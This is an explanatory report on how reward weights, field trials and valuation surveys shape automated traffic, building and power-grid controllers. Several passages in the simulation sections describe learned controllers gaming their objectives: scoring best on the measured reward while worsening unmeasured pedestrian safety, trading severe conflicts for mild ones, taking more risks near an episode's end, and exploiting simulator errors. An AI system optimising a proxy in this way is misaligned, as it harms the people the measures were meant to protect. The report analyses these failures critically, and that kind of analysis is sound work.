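| Controller and goals | Jaywalkers | Delay on foot | Vehicle delay | Pedestrian safety cost | Vehicle safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional signal | 194 | 15.9 h | 22.0 h | $482 | $9,993 |
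| Delay and jaywalking | 78 | 10.2 h | 24.0 h | $421 | $29,807 |
| Delay only | 85 | 10.7 h | 23.1 h | $629 | $12,987 |
| Jaywalking only | 73 | 9.9 h | 22.7 h | $690 | $31,506 |
| Delay and jaywalking (DDPG) | 53 | 6.4 h | 9.9 h | $921 | $54,277 |

The learner trained only to reduce jaywalking produced less of both kinds of delay than the learner trained only to reduce delay. At this junction, the algorithm mattered more than the goals. Changing the algorithm while keeping the same two goals more than halved vehicle delay.

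DDPG did best on everything the reward measured but worst, on average, on both safety measures, which the reward left out. The jaywalker count was meant to protect pedestrians, but DDPG had the fewest jaywalkers and the worst result for pedestrian safety. The count treats crossing an empty road the same as running in front of a lorry, and it omits people hit while crossing on green.

The controllers ranked differently in other traffic. When most vehicles and pedestrians were heading for one corner, DDPG had the lowest safety costs among the controllers tested with jaywalkers. A city therefore could not use the peak-hour results to choose a controller for traffic before an event such as a football match.

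### Rare harms

In the jaywalking study, the controller with both goals has an average hourly vehicle safety cost of $29,807, with a standard deviation of $347,728. One near miss priced as an almost certain death, in one of the 500 hours, would produce nearly all of that spread and add about $15,600 to the average. Without it, the controller's average would be roughly $14,200, much closer to the conventional signal's $9,993. The apparent tripling of vehicle risk may therefore come mostly from one near miss.

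A learner faces the opposite problem when the rare event never occurs in training. Suppose a signal plan causes one death in every 10 million cycles, or about one every 28 years with 90-second cycles. At $7.81 million per death, the expected cost is 78 cents per cycle. If the plan also saved 100 vehicle-seconds per cycle, worth about a dollar, a controller using these prices would accept the risk. People can reasonably disagree about whether that trade is acceptable.

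However, the controller would probably never make the comparison. A thousand simulated hours contain 40,000 such cycles, so the death would have only about a 0.4% chance of occurring even once. If it did not occur, the controller would learn that the plan had no such risk, and a tenfold increase in the penalty for a death would make no difference.

Researchers can create dangerous situations on purpose and then correct for how rare they are. They can also make the reward depend on the worst few per cent of outcomes rather than the average. Both methods help only with harms that the simulator can produce.

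### Near misses and real crashes

Because crashes are rare, these studies measure near misses. Mirbakhsh and Azizi count a conflict whenever the time to collision falls below 3 seconds, so 2.9 seconds counts the same as half a second. On the curve that Chan's group uses, a conflict at half a second is about 120 times as likely to end in a crash as one at 2.9 seconds. A controller could therefore reduce Mirbakhsh and Azizi's count for Changsha by preventing many mild conflicts while allowing a few severe ones.

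Chan's group reported very different pedestrian safety costs for what should be nearly the same situation. The MOMSATC and jaywalking studies used identical demand, and their conventional signals produced almost identical delays. Without jaywalkers, the cost was $8,029 an hour in the MOMSATC study and $128 in the jaywalking study. The simulated pedestrians behaved alike in both, so the difference probably comes mainly from how the researchers calculated risk.

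The dollar figures may also be too high. At $9,993 an hour, vehicle conflicts at a single junction would cost about $7.3 million a year over two peak hours a day, nearly the value of one death. Few junctions can be that dangerous, since Australia had 1,194 road deaths in total in 2022. Inflated figures may still rank signal plans correctly by risk. But if they are ten times too high, a controller that adds risk to delay will give safety ten times its intended weight.

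### Comfort and energy in buildings

Building controllers have the same difficulty with units. Sinergym, a simulation environment developed at the University of Granada, offers a standard reward of this form:

r = −ω·λₚ·P − (1 − ω)·λₜ·T

P is the power in use, T is how many degrees the room is outside the comfort range, and ω sets the balance between them. The constants λₚ and λₜ put watts and degrees on a similar scale.

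With ω = 0.5, λₚ = 0.0001 and λₜ = 1, using 4,000 watts to keep a small office comfortable scores −0.2. Using 1,000 watts leaves the office half a degree too warm and scores −0.3, so the controller learns to keep it comfortable. In a building that needs ten times the power, the same two options score −2.0 and −0.75, so the controller learns to leave it too warm. More people are probably uncomfortable in the larger building, but the formula doesn't account for the number of people affected.

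A reward with only these two terms also leaves out air quality, so a controller that operates the ventilation can save energy by closing the vents. BOPTEST, a set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers, reports air quality separately from temperature, energy, cost, emissions and peak demand. This lets researchers see when a controller has neglected air quality, but doesn't prevent the controller from doing so.

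The main alternative to a learned controller is the predictive controller described earlier, which plans ahead using a model of the building. In 2022, Javier Arroyo and colleagues compared the two in BOPTEST. Their purely learned controller could not reliably keep to the temperature limits, even though it was trained on the same building model that the predictive controller used. A hybrid that combined planning with learning stayed within the limits and performed about as well as predictive control. Predictive control includes the limits in each plan, whereas a purely learned controller is trained to stay within them only through penalties for crossing them.

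Several buildings can also create a conflict that none of their controllers measures. If ten homes on a street each use 3 kilowatts in the evening, together they draw 30. Suppose electricity becomes cheaper at midnight, and every home starts charging a battery at 5 kilowatts while using 1 for other purposes. The street now draws 60 kilowatts, twice its old peak, although each controller has correctly reduced its own household's bill.

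CityLearn, a simulator for groups of buildings, was designed for this kind of problem. Its 2023 competition scored entries on comfort, emissions, strain on the grid and resilience during power cuts. A shared penalty for peak demand would encourage the ten homes to take turns, but the designers would still need a rule for dividing the savings to determine whose battery charges during the cheapest hour.

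### Keeping a power grid running

Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network* for learned grid controllers. The competitions use the simulator Grid2Op, which advances in five-minute steps and ends a run if there is a blackout. A controller can reconnect lines, change how lines join inside a substation or shift production between power plants. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

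The score includes both operating costs and reliability, but the effect of a blackout on it depends mainly on how much time remains. In an invented example, a controller earns one point for every step without a blackout, and shifting production lowers the score by 5 points but cuts the chance of an imminent blackout from 2% to 1%. With 1,000 steps left, the shift saves 10 points on average, so it is worth making. With 300 steps left, it saves only 3, so a controller that knows how much time is left learns to take more risks near the end, even though a real grid has no last step.

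Successful entries have often limited what the learned part of the controller does. Deunsol Yoon and colleagues won a 2020 competition with a controller that intervened only when a line was close to its limit. Other teams had the learner propose a short list of actions, tried each in a quick simulation and used the one that left the lines least loaded. The 2021 competition added the goal of warning a human operator before trouble came. Each controller could give only a limited number of warnings, because an operator who receives too many will start to ignore them.

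Grid2Op calculates steady power flows, so it does not reproduce rapid swings in voltage and frequency. These swings can bring down a grid within seconds, which is why AEMO ranks its stability limits above its thermal limits. A controller that scores perfectly in the competition has learned to manage overloaded lines but has not been trained to handle these swings.

### Correcting unsafe actions

Designers can also enforce hard limits separately instead of including them in the reward. A *safety filter* checks each action before it reaches the equipment, and the simplest filters block forbidden actions. Chan and colleagues describe SafeLight, a traffic controller that adds a safety module to a learner to prevent dangerous turns across oncoming traffic.

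When actions are quantities, such as charging rates, a filter can change them to the nearest permitted values. If a₀ is the proposed action and the limit is g·a ≤ L, the corrected action is

a = a₀ − max(0, (g·a₀ − L) / (g·g)) · g

Suppose two electric cars share a cable that can carry 10 kilowatts, and the controller proposes charging them at 7 and 5. The total is 2 kilowatts over the limit, so the filter switches to the nearest safe rates, 6 and 4, by taking 1 from each car. This keeps the cable safe, but the definition of "nearest" also determines how the drivers share the cut. The filter makes the same correction even if the first driver has to leave in an hour and the second is staying until tomorrow.

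Training with the filter in place can reduce this problem, because the controller then learns from the corrected actions. Given a goal for departure times, it could learn to propose 7 and 3 without correction. In 2021, Bingqing Chen and colleagues tested such a method, called PROF. In a building, it met the comfort requirements and used 4% less energy than the best existing methods. On a simulated local grid with solar power, it kept every voltage within its limits while learning to waste as little solar energy as possible.

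The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the filter's model. If a hot day reduces the cable's safe capacity to 9 kilowatts and nobody updates the limit, the filter will allow any overload up to the old limit.

When a goal is harder to state as a limit on each action, designers can limit an average during training instead. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach because most learning controllers for traffic signals didn't account for fairness and air quality. Like the thermostat's limit on average discomfort, a limit on average waiting time doesn't protect the few people who wait longest.

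### What the simulator leaves out

Simulated people behave as researchers have programmed them to. In the jaywalking study, about 14% of pedestrians cross immediately, 36% look for a gap and 50% always wait for the green. These proportions come from observations of real pedestrians, but they stay the same whatever the controller does. Some real pedestrians who look for gaps might learn to wait if a new signal gave them a green sooner, and some who always wait might stop waiting if the signal became unpredictable.

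The MOMSATC study doesn't include this behaviour. Its controller adds about 14 seconds to pedestrians' average wait, and the jaywalking study suggests that longer waits lead more people to cross on red. The real safety gain could therefore be smaller than the simulated one. A similar problem can occur in buildings, where a resident who is too warm may open a window or switch on a portable air conditioner, which would undo the energy savings.

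Simulations also lack faults unless someone adds them. A broken detector might report a permanent queue on an empty side street, and a controller that was never trained with such a fault could keep giving that street a green light. Some grid competitions include an opponent that disconnects lines during the run, which teaches controllers to leave some spare capacity but doesn't prepare them for a false reading from a working line.

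Chan and colleagues used the same simulation model to produce the data for their risk predictor and to test the finished controller. Any error in how simulated drivers brake or choose gaps would affect both the predictor and the test, and the controller could learn to exploit it. Testing in a second simulator with different driver behaviour would reveal some of these errors before the controller reaches a real junction.

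## Field trials: thermostats, car charging and signals measured in use

In a field trial, the controller runs in real homes or on real roads, so researchers can observe how people react to it. To measure its effect, they also need to know what would have happened without it.

### Why trials assign homes at random

Suppose a family installs a smart thermostat and its next July bill is 10% lower. The thermostat may have saved the money, or July may have been cooler. Comparing the family with neighbours who kept their old thermostats removes the effect of the weather. But people who buy a smart thermostat may already have decided to save energy, and would have cut their bills anyway. If researchers choose at random who gets the device, the two groups should differ only by chance in everything else. Researchers can then use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

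In *Go for the Silver?*, Spurlock, Cappers and colleagues tested how accurate estimates are without randomisation. They took randomised trials of time-varying electricity prices in Sacramento and re-estimated the effects without using the random assignment. Comparing customers who enrolled with customers who had never heard of the trial tended to underestimate the effect, even after adjusting for earlier electricity use, while comparing customers just above and just below an eligibility cutoff tended to overestimate it. The errors were generally larger when customers had to sign up, which at most 20% did, than when the utility enrolled them by default and at least 90% stayed.

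Utilities often set payments for demand response by comparing a household's use during an event with its use on recent ordinary days, which can miss part of the response. Suppose a household in the programme gets into the habit of using 2.5 kilowatt-hours in the peak period instead of its usual 3, and cuts that to 2 during an event. The utility would credit it with saving 0.5, although the programme has reduced its use by 1. Spurlock and colleagues found that this method tended to underestimate savings, which they attribute to habits that carry over from one day to the next.

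Researchers can also randomise homes separately for each event. For its *Smart Thermostat Time-of-Use Automation Study*, the Californian utility PG&E recruited 11,320 homes in 2021 and called 14 events, randomly reassigning the homes each time. A home whose thermostat responded to one event could therefore serve as a comparison in the next, in different weather and at a different time of day.

### Thermostats that saved no measurable energy

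*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised trials in northern and central California. Recruiters at shopping malls, markets and festivals signed up about 1,380 households. Half were offered a free, professionally installed smart thermostat, and the other half kept their existing thermostats. Installers succeeded in 73% of the homes with an offer, and the estimates below correct for the rest.

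The thermostat let residents program a schedule and change the temperature from a phone. It also compared their settings with those of similar households to encourage them to save. The researchers had up to 18 months of meter readings, which they compared with the savings that engineers had predicted for Californian homes. The confidence intervals follow from their standard errors:

| Energy | Predicted change | Measured change | 95% confidence interval |
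|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.1% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
| Natural gas | −4.0% | +1.7% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

The gas result contradicts the prediction, but the electricity result does not, because the predicted saving of 1.3% lies well inside the interval. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimates reject the electricity prediction too, but the standard errors in their own table are too large to support that claim. The trials do rule out a large electricity saving.

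Manufacturers had advertised much larger savings. ecobee claimed up to 23% on heating and cooling, compared with a home held at one temperature all day. Many people with an ordinary thermostat already turn the heating down at night, so they would save less. Nest based its claim of 10 to 15% savings on early buyers who had chosen the product themselves.

### What residents did with the settings

Brandon and colleagues attribute the missing savings to how people used the thermostat. They had a log of almost 4 million events from 372 homes, mostly in northern California. Nearly every household programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. Typical settings were close to the US Department of Energy's advice of 68 °F (20 °C) for heating and 78 °F (26 °C) for cooling.

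Residents then overrode the schedule 1.7 times a day on average. Most of these changes increased energy use by making the home warmer in winter or cooler in summer. The phone app made it easy to save energy when leaving the house, but it also let someone who was cold in bed turn on the heating without getting up.

The log only partly supports this explanation. Households that programmed more settings than the median used about 8% less gas than the comparison group, and the top tenth used 19% less. The tenth with the most schedule overrides used about 32% more. But the half with the fewest overrides had no detectable saving, which is hard to explain if overrides were the main problem. Brandon and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause, because a family that programs its thermostat carefully may be careful with gas in other ways.

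The researchers had no record of how residents set their old thermostats. If residents had already been turning the heating down by hand when they went out, a programmed schedule would save little even if nobody overrode it.

The smart thermostats appeared to reduce electricity use by about 4% on the 18 days when PG&E asked customers to save electricity. But they produced no detectable saving during 173 hourly alerts from the state's grid operator, and on PG&E's days the homes tended to cut their use before the peak period and raise it again before the period ended. With so few days, this is weak evidence that the thermostats work when savings are most needed.

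### Letting the thermostat respond to prices

Residents chose the schedule in the California trials, whereas *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of software that changes the schedule for them. The homes were in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at busy times, and all already had an ecobee thermostat. The software could cool a home before prices rose, then let it get warmer during the expensive period from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m.

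In August 2019, ecobee invited a randomly chosen group to try its new software. The analysis covers 1,319 homes in that group and 814 that got no invitation. About 80% of the invited homes enrolled, but many residents did not enter their electricity supplier or price plan during set-up, and only 367 homes had the price feature active.

In homes that used it, the feature raised the target temperature by about 0.9 °C in the expensive period and cut air conditioner running time by 7.3 minutes per hour. Homes without an invitation averaged 8.25 minutes per hour, so the reduction was about 88%, with a confidence interval from roughly 60% to more than 100%. Across all invited homes, including those that never activated the feature, the reduction was 1.7 minutes per hour, or 21%. A utility planning for next summer needs the smaller figure, unless it can make the set-up easier.

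Blonz and colleagues estimate that each home using the feature saved 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, or C$20 to C$27 over the summer. They did not have the homes' electricity bills, so they calculated the savings from running time and the efficiency of typical air conditioners in the province.

These results are compatible with the California ones because the trials tested different things. A thermostat that makes it easier for owners to get the settings they prefer won't necessarily save energy. The Ontario software gave cost more weight than residents' own schedules had, and most residents left it that way.

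### Who got warmer

Homes that saved money did not always become less comfortable. Blonz and colleagues divided homes into three equal groups by how often the thermostat's sensors detected movement during the day. Air conditioners ran less in all three groups. Only the group that was usually at home had a detectable increase in discomfort, averaging about 0.3 °C above the preferred temperature between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. In the other two groups, the software reduced running time mostly by not cooling empty rooms.

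The researchers measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual July setting, and counted it only in hours when a sensor detected movement. Someone lying ill in a room without a sensor would add nothing to the total. People at home all day may include retired people, parents with babies and people with health problems, so an average over all homes gives little information about those who could be harmed by heat.

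The households that were usually at home saved about 25 cents a day in exchange for 0.3 °C of extra warmth, or roughly C$0.70 to C$1.00 for each degree Celsius sustained through the day. A resident who would pay C$2 a day to avoid a degree of extra warmth would lose 60 cents' worth of comfort, more than the saving, so the feature would not be worth having. A resident who would pay only C$0.50 would lose 15 cents' worth and would be right to leave it on.

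ecobee made that choice for many of its customers in advance. Enrolment included a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 saved the most and 1 switched the feature off, and the default was 4. By the following January, 72% of households still had their original setting. Of the 318 that had changed it, 55% had moved towards comfort and 45% towards savings. If the default had been much too warm for most people, nearly all the changes would probably have been towards comfort. The even split is some evidence that it suited the people who paid attention to it, though the 72% may simply never have looked at it again.

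### Who has to press the button

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that inattention matters in a 17-month trial with a large Canadian utility. Households in three programmes earned money by using less electricity during three-hour events, about three or four a month. Each household had its own random schedule of events, so the researchers could compare its electricity use with its own use on other days and with that of other homes at the same hour.

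In the first two programmes below, the utility installed controllers on electric heaters, water heaters or car chargers. In the first, the utility also operated them, and residents could opt out by pressing a button in an app. In the second, residents had to turn the devices down themselves through the app. Households in the third had no such controllers.

| Programme | Households | Accepted the offer | Average cut during events |
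|---|---|---|---|
| Utility operates the devices | 177 | 42% | 26.3% |
| Residents operate them by app | 184 | 48% | 4.8% |
| Residents respond by hand | 242 | 59% | 5.3% |

The remote controls made no detectable difference until the utility took over operating them. Doubling the reward in some evening events, from C$3 to C$6 for a household that halved its consumption, left the average response about the same.

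The utility-run programme attracted fewer households, so its advantage would be smaller across a wider population. If everyone who declined would have saved nothing, the average cut among all invited households would be about 11% with utility control, still several times the 2% and 3% in the other two groups.

A few households in the other two programmes saved a lot, but they opened the app on more than half of all days. A few dollars a month was probably not worth that much attention to most people. In the utility-run programme, homes cut their use by about 22% even on event days when nobody opened the app.

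Electricity use jumped when an event ended, as heaters warmed cold rooms and tanks and cars resumed charging. This did little harm to the grid in the trial, because households had events on different days. In ordinary use, a utility would call an event for thousands of homes at once, which could create a new peak when it ended. Bailey and colleagues note that the utility could reduce that peak by ending the event at slightly different times in different homes.

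### Charging cars while nobody is waiting

The 26.3% combines heating, hot water and cars, so it doesn't show how much of the cut came from charging. The same four researchers ran a separate field experiment with electric-car owners. Cheaper electricity at night shifted charging to those hours, but so many cars started together that they produced new and larger peaks on local equipment. The ten simulated homes had the same problem with their batteries at midnight. When the utility scheduled the charging centrally, it spread the load out, and the owners tolerated this well.

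Car charging is easier to reschedule than cooling because the owner usually cares only about the battery level at departure. Suppose a car arrives at 7 p.m., needs 14 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m. and charges at 7 kilowatts. The utility can choose any two of the twelve hours to charge it. But if the utility delays charging and the owner has to leave unexpectedly at 10 p.m., the car could be short of power. A managed charger therefore needs to bring the battery to a minimum level immediately, or have a button that starts charging at once.

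### What an override measures

An override is direct evidence about a controller's comfort weight. If residents regularly reverse a change that saves 25 cents, they must value the lost comfort at more than 25 cents plus the trouble of reversing it. A lack of overrides is much weaker evidence that they value the comfort at less than the saving. In the Canadian trial, residents in the utility-run programme opted out for only 4% of the devices connected during events. But most people in the neighbouring programme would not use the same app to earn money. If the small effort of using the app stopped them, it may also have stopped some uncomfortable people from opting out.

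Thermostats accounted for 90% of the opt-outs. People notice a cold room within minutes, but a water heater with a large enough tank can stay off for three hours without anyone noticing. A utility could therefore hold back water heaters and cars first and heating last.

Override rates from different trials are hard to compare. The California figure of 1.7 overrides a day covers heating and cooling at all hours. Blonz and colleagues found overrides on about 5% of summer days, but they counted only manual changes made between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., on days when no manual setting was already in force at 10 a.m. Before the trial, their thermostats were on a manual setting about a third of the time. The 5% also includes homes without the new feature, so it doesn't measure how often people objected to the feature.

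Two patterns suggest that residents overrode the software because they were uncomfortable. In Ontario, the gap between actual and preferred temperature rose sharply in the minutes before people intervened. Overrides also occurred on 2.8% of days that stayed below 70 °F (21 °C) and on more than 6% of days above 80 °F (27 °C). Overrides cancelled essentially all of the software's change to the temperature, but they were too rare to remove much of the total saving.

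Some people override the thermostat because they have just come home, not because the controller has a weight wrong. A few Californian households scheduled their heating at about 55 °F (13 °C) from the morning and overrode it whenever they got home, because they left at a regular time but returned at an irregular one. A controller that treated these overrides as complaints would start heating an empty house every afternoon.

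Designers also decide which overrides the controller learns from. The Californian thermostat offered to make a temporary change permanent if the change used less energy, but Brandon and colleagues describe no such offer for changes that used more. A feature like this can shift a household's schedule towards saving energy even if the residents override it equally often in both directions.

### Adaptive signals on real roads

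Drivers cannot override a traffic signal, so researchers have to measure its effects on them directly. Many evaluations compare travel before and after a city changes its signals, so their results depend partly on how good the old timings were and on whether traffic changed in the meantime.

Surtrac, an adaptive traffic signal system from Carnegie Mellon University, is a well-known early example. In 2012 its developers installed it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district and sent test cars along a set of routes before and after. The developers reported that travel times fell by about 25%, the time cars spent waiting by about 40%, and emissions, which they calculated from the cars' movements, by 21%. They couldn't use the test cars to measure how long pedestrians waited to cross.

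Virginia's transport researchers evaluated a different adaptive system on 13 roads and published the results in 2015. Traffic on the main roads generally improved, except where it already flowed well or was too heavy for any timing to help. Delays on side streets generally increased, though total delay usually fell. Crashes at the junctions fell by 17%, with no statistically significant change in crashes that killed or injured someone.

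Total delay can fall even when a small group of drivers waits much longer. If 1,000 drivers on the main road each save 10 seconds and 100 on the side street each wait 40 seconds longer, the total falls by 6,000 seconds, although each side-street driver loses four times as much time as each main-road driver gains. Whether that is acceptable depends on who uses the side street and how long they were waiting before.

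Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend new traffic signal timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. In 2023 Google said early results showed the potential for up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. These are Google's own figures, and they describe the best case rather than the average. Like vehicle delay, a count of vehicle stops leaves out bus passengers and pedestrians.

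A city could test such recommendations the way PG&E tested its thermostats, by switching between the old and new timings on randomly chosen days. Over a few months, this would allow the two timings to be compared at the same junction in similar traffic. Observers or cameras would also have to record how long pedestrians and side-street traffic wait.

### Pedestrian head starts and crashes

Evaluating safety takes longer because crashes at any one junction are rare. Before-and-after comparisons can also make new signals look more effective than they are. Suppose a city's junctions average two pedestrian crashes a year, and the city changes the signals at those that had four last year. Some of those junctions were just unlucky, so their crashes will probably fall next year even if the new signals do nothing. Careful studies use similar junctions elsewhere to estimate how many crashes to expect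 without the change.

A 2010 evaluation of leading pedestrian intervals at ten junctions in State College, Pennsylvania, estimated that they reduced crashes between vehicles and pedestrians by about 59%. A larger 2018 study for the Federal Highway Administration, with junctions in Chicago, New York and Charlotte, estimated a 13% reduction. The 13% figure is safer for planning, because a handful of crashes can greatly change the percentage when there are only ten junctions, and drivers in a college town may behave differently from those in a large city.

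A 13% reduction is still valuable. At 100 junctions with two pedestrian crashes a year each, it would prevent about 26 crashes annually. But crash studies don't measure delays, such as the longer waits for pedestrians at the hypothetical junction described earlier.

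## Surveys and user studies: where the weights come from and whom they suit

Field trials can measure how many seconds a signal saves or how much warmer a house gets, but not what a second or a degree is worth compared with money, an injury or a power cut. Planners usually take those values from surveys, or from what people already pay to avoid similar harms. Researchers who study smart homes ask residents which outcomes they would prefer.

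### What Texans would pay to avoid an outage

The *value of lost load* is an estimate of what a unit of undelivered electricity costs the customers who lose it. In spring 2024, the consulting firm Brattle ran the first comprehensive survey of that value in the region that the Texas grid operator ERCOT serves. The *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) explains how Brattle turned the answers into a single figure.

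Households imagined that a company offered them backup power during a specific outage for a one-time fee. They saw a price and said whether they would buy. Anyone who accepted a low price then saw a higher one, and anyone who refused a high price saw a lower one. Businesses instead estimated what the outage would cost them, after thinking through items such as lost sales and spoiled stock. Each respondent considered eight outages, which differed in season, length and whether there was a warning.

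Invitations went by email to 88,667 households and 148,729 businesses. Of these, 2,991 households (3.4%) and 1,711 businesses (1.2%) finished the survey. Because just 36 of the businesses were large, Brattle added 26 responses from a similar survey by a Texas utility. Brattle then used census data to correct for differences between the respondents and the population.

On average, households would pay $7.03 to avoid a one-hour outage and $11.72 to avoid a two-hour one, plus $1.38 for each further hour up to 16. A warning lowered these amounts by $1.65. To compare outages with the cost of power plants, planners need a value per megawatt-hour. The average household uses about 1.8 kilowatt-hours in an hour, so $7.03 per household becomes $3,964 per megawatt-hour.

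### How small businesses dominate the average

Brattle weighted each group's value by its share of electricity consumption. The shares below are the ones implied by the study's averages for outages of different lengths:

| Customers | Share of consumption | Value per MWh, one-hour outage | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 30% | $3,964 | $1,200 (3%) |
| Small businesses | 3% | $666,907 | $19,300 (54%) |
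| Medium and large businesses | 67% | $22,721 | $15,200 (43%) |
| All customers | 100% | $35,685 | $35,700 |

Small businesses use 3% of the electricity but account for more than half of the average. If their value were half as high, the average would fall to about $26,000, and without them it would be about $16,900. If households' value doubled, the average would rise by only 3%.

Sergici, who co-wrote the study, explains in the presentation *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region* that small businesses reported moderate losses per outage but use very little electricity. A shop that uses 2 kilowatt-hours in an hour and loses $1,334 has a value of lost load of $667,000 per megawatt-hour. A factory could lose a hundred times as much and still have a far lower value per megawatt-hour because it uses so much more electricity.

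The shop's loss may also be smaller than it seems. Lost revenue was the largest cost in every sector, but some customers will come back the next day or buy the same thing from a shop that still has power, so the region as a whole may lose little even when one shop loses a sale. Respondents could subtract savings, but these came to no more than 2.5% of costs. Over half of the Texas average therefore depends on how carefully about 1,100 small businesses estimated their losses. The average's 95% confidence interval, about $25,000 to $53,000, accounts only for sampling error, not for a shared tendency to overestimate.

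The average also depends on whose outages it covers. Some large industrial customers connect directly to the transmission system, and utilities rarely disconnect them in a shortage. Leaving them out raises the average to $61,394, because the remaining customers lose more per megawatt-hour. Brattle thinks this figure may be more relevant to decisions about preventing load shedding. ERCOT preferred the lower one, partly because it knew of no other region that excluded such customers.

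### From the survey to the grid

Suppose a new plant would cost $7 million a year more than it earns and prevent 250 megawatt-hours of outages a year. That is $28,000 per megawatt-hour of outages prevented. The plant is worth building at the $35,000 that ERCOT recommended after the survey, but not at the $25,000 that Texas had used as an interim value. The value for households alone is far below $28,000, so it would not justify the plant either. The state's regulator adopted the new estimates for its work on market design, according to Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*.

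ERCOT used a different value of lost load in running the grid. ACP's *Storage in ERCOT 2024 Analysis* (2024), from a clean-energy trade association, describes how ERCOT raised real-time prices as reserves ran low. The increase depended on the value of lost load and the probability of having to disconnect customers. In simplified form, a 5% probability and a value of $5,000 add $250 per megawatt-hour. With the survey's value, the same probability would add almost $1,800. Officials set the $5,000, which ERCOT described in December 2023 as "administratively established", without taking it from a survey. Surveys thus influence which plants and lines get built, but officials have more often chosen the numbers used to run the grid from minute to minute, including the penalty prices in Australian dispatch.

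### Seconds and lives

Road planners need a price for both time and safety. The US Department of Transportation values an hour of local personal travel at half the median household's hourly income. If that income is $40 an hour, an hour in a car counts as $20. Time spent walking or waiting outside a vehicle counts double, at $40 an hour, because people dislike it more.

The value of preventing a death is the sum of many small payments. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department used that figure for 2023. It comes mainly from studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous work, whereas Britain's value comes from surveys.

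If removing a protected turn arrow saved each vehicle 2 seconds on average at a junction with 20,000 vehicles a day, people would save about 4,900 hours a year, worth $97,000, assuming 1.2 people per vehicle. One extra death every 136 years would cancel the benefit. So would one extra serious injury every 14 years, since the department counts a serious injury as 10.5% of a death.

An engineer could confirm the 2 seconds within weeks but could never observe a change of one death in 136 years at a single junction. The risk estimate has to come from crash records at many similar junctions or from near misses, so it will be much less certain than the time estimate. An engineer who counted only what had been measured on site would remove the arrow.

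People also disagree about whether a saving of 2 seconds is worth anything. Nobody can do much with 2 seconds, and if they count as zero, even a tiny added risk is too much. The usual reply is that ten such junctions in a row save 20 seconds, and that under a rule ignoring small savings, each of the ten changes would be rejected separately but all ten would be accepted as a single project. That is a good reason to count small savings, but it applies equally to small risks.

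### What residents want when routines clash

Nobody publishes official weights for outcomes such as a cold bedroom or an unlocked door. Zaidi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*, looked for a general rule by asking people to rate outcomes. In one of their examples, a fire alarm routine unlocks the front door at 8:59 p.m., and a security routine locks it again at 9.

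The researchers compared ten ways to settle such conflicts. A system could, for example, cancel the new routine, drop the rest of the old one, pause the old one until the new one finishes, or carry out every command at its scheduled time, as Google Home does. In an online survey, each participant read four scenarios from a set of 20 and rated the possible outcomes from 1 to 5.

Participants gave 63% of outcomes a favourable rating and 17% an unfavourable one. Cancelling the new routine had the lowest average rating, and dropping the rest of the old one had one of the highest, perhaps because the newer routine seemed more urgent. But the differences were small, and the estimates for most methods overlapped. In one scenario, restoring the earlier state before running the new routine did much better than overriding the conflicting commands, and in another it did much worse.

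Two participants who both said they cared about keeping to their schedule still rated outcomes differently. One gave two outcomes a 4 and a 5, while the other gave both a 2. Ranking motives, as the Alexa add-on does, would not have revealed this difference.

The evidence is weaker than the number of ratings suggests. Of 197 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 81, most of them because their personal details did not match those they had given earlier. All 81 had passed the attention checks, so the checks may also have missed careless answers among the other 116. The statistical model explained only 3% of the variation in ratings, which could reflect personal taste, careless answers or both. Two-thirds of participants were men, and only 1% were 65 or older. The study gives good reason to doubt that one rule suits every conflict, but it can't supply the weights for a household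 with an elderly resident.

### Confidence without understanding

Ratings also assume that people understand what they are rating. In a bachelor's thesis from RWTH Aachen University, *Can Smart Home Action Multiplexing Solve Priority Conflicts?*, Baicu (2023) tested this with 24 people and one lamp. The lamp turned yellow when a door opened and blue when a window opened. Participants watched the lamp and said what had happened.

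In some trials, the door had priority, so if the door opened first and the window second, the lamp stayed yellow. Participants were generally very confident about the trials with priorities and found them easy. But when the lamp stayed yellow, only 9 of the 24 realised that the window might be open too. In a similar test with brightness, 5 of 24 recognised that the lamp could be hiding a second event.

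Other trials had no priorities, and the lamp signalled that both were open by alternating between yellow and blue or by mixing them into green. At least 15 of the 24 participants interpreted these signals correctly. Yet participants ranked plain yellow and plain blue, the familiar colours from the rules, as the most understandable, even though a single colour doesn't show whether there is a conflict.

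All the participants were between 20 and 27, and a lamp is an unusual way to report an open window, so the exact proportions may not apply to other homes. The mismatch still matters for anyone who chooses a method by asking users which they like. Residents can rate a priority order as very clear because they never notice the commands it discards. A better test would also check whether they know what the system did and what it left undone.

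### Bargaining with the coffee machine

Participants in the Aachen test only had to interpret a conflict. To explore what it might be like to live with one, Cila, Lupetti and colleagues hired four professional actors for an eight-hour session in which some played smart devices and another played the resident (*Dramatic Things*, 2025).

In one scene, the resident has programmed the coffee machine to serve at most two cups a day. She comes home cold on a snowy April day and asks for a third, but the machine refuses and reminds her of the limit. The actor said afterwards that she was less upset about the coffee than about having no way to explain that the day was exceptional. In another scene, the thermostat keeps closing the curtains to keep out the heat while a smart flowerpot keeps opening them for the plant, until the curtain breaks.

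The actor playing the resident eventually found compromises, such as moving the plant and leaving the curtain half open. By then he no longer felt at home and concluded, "You are working for the devices."

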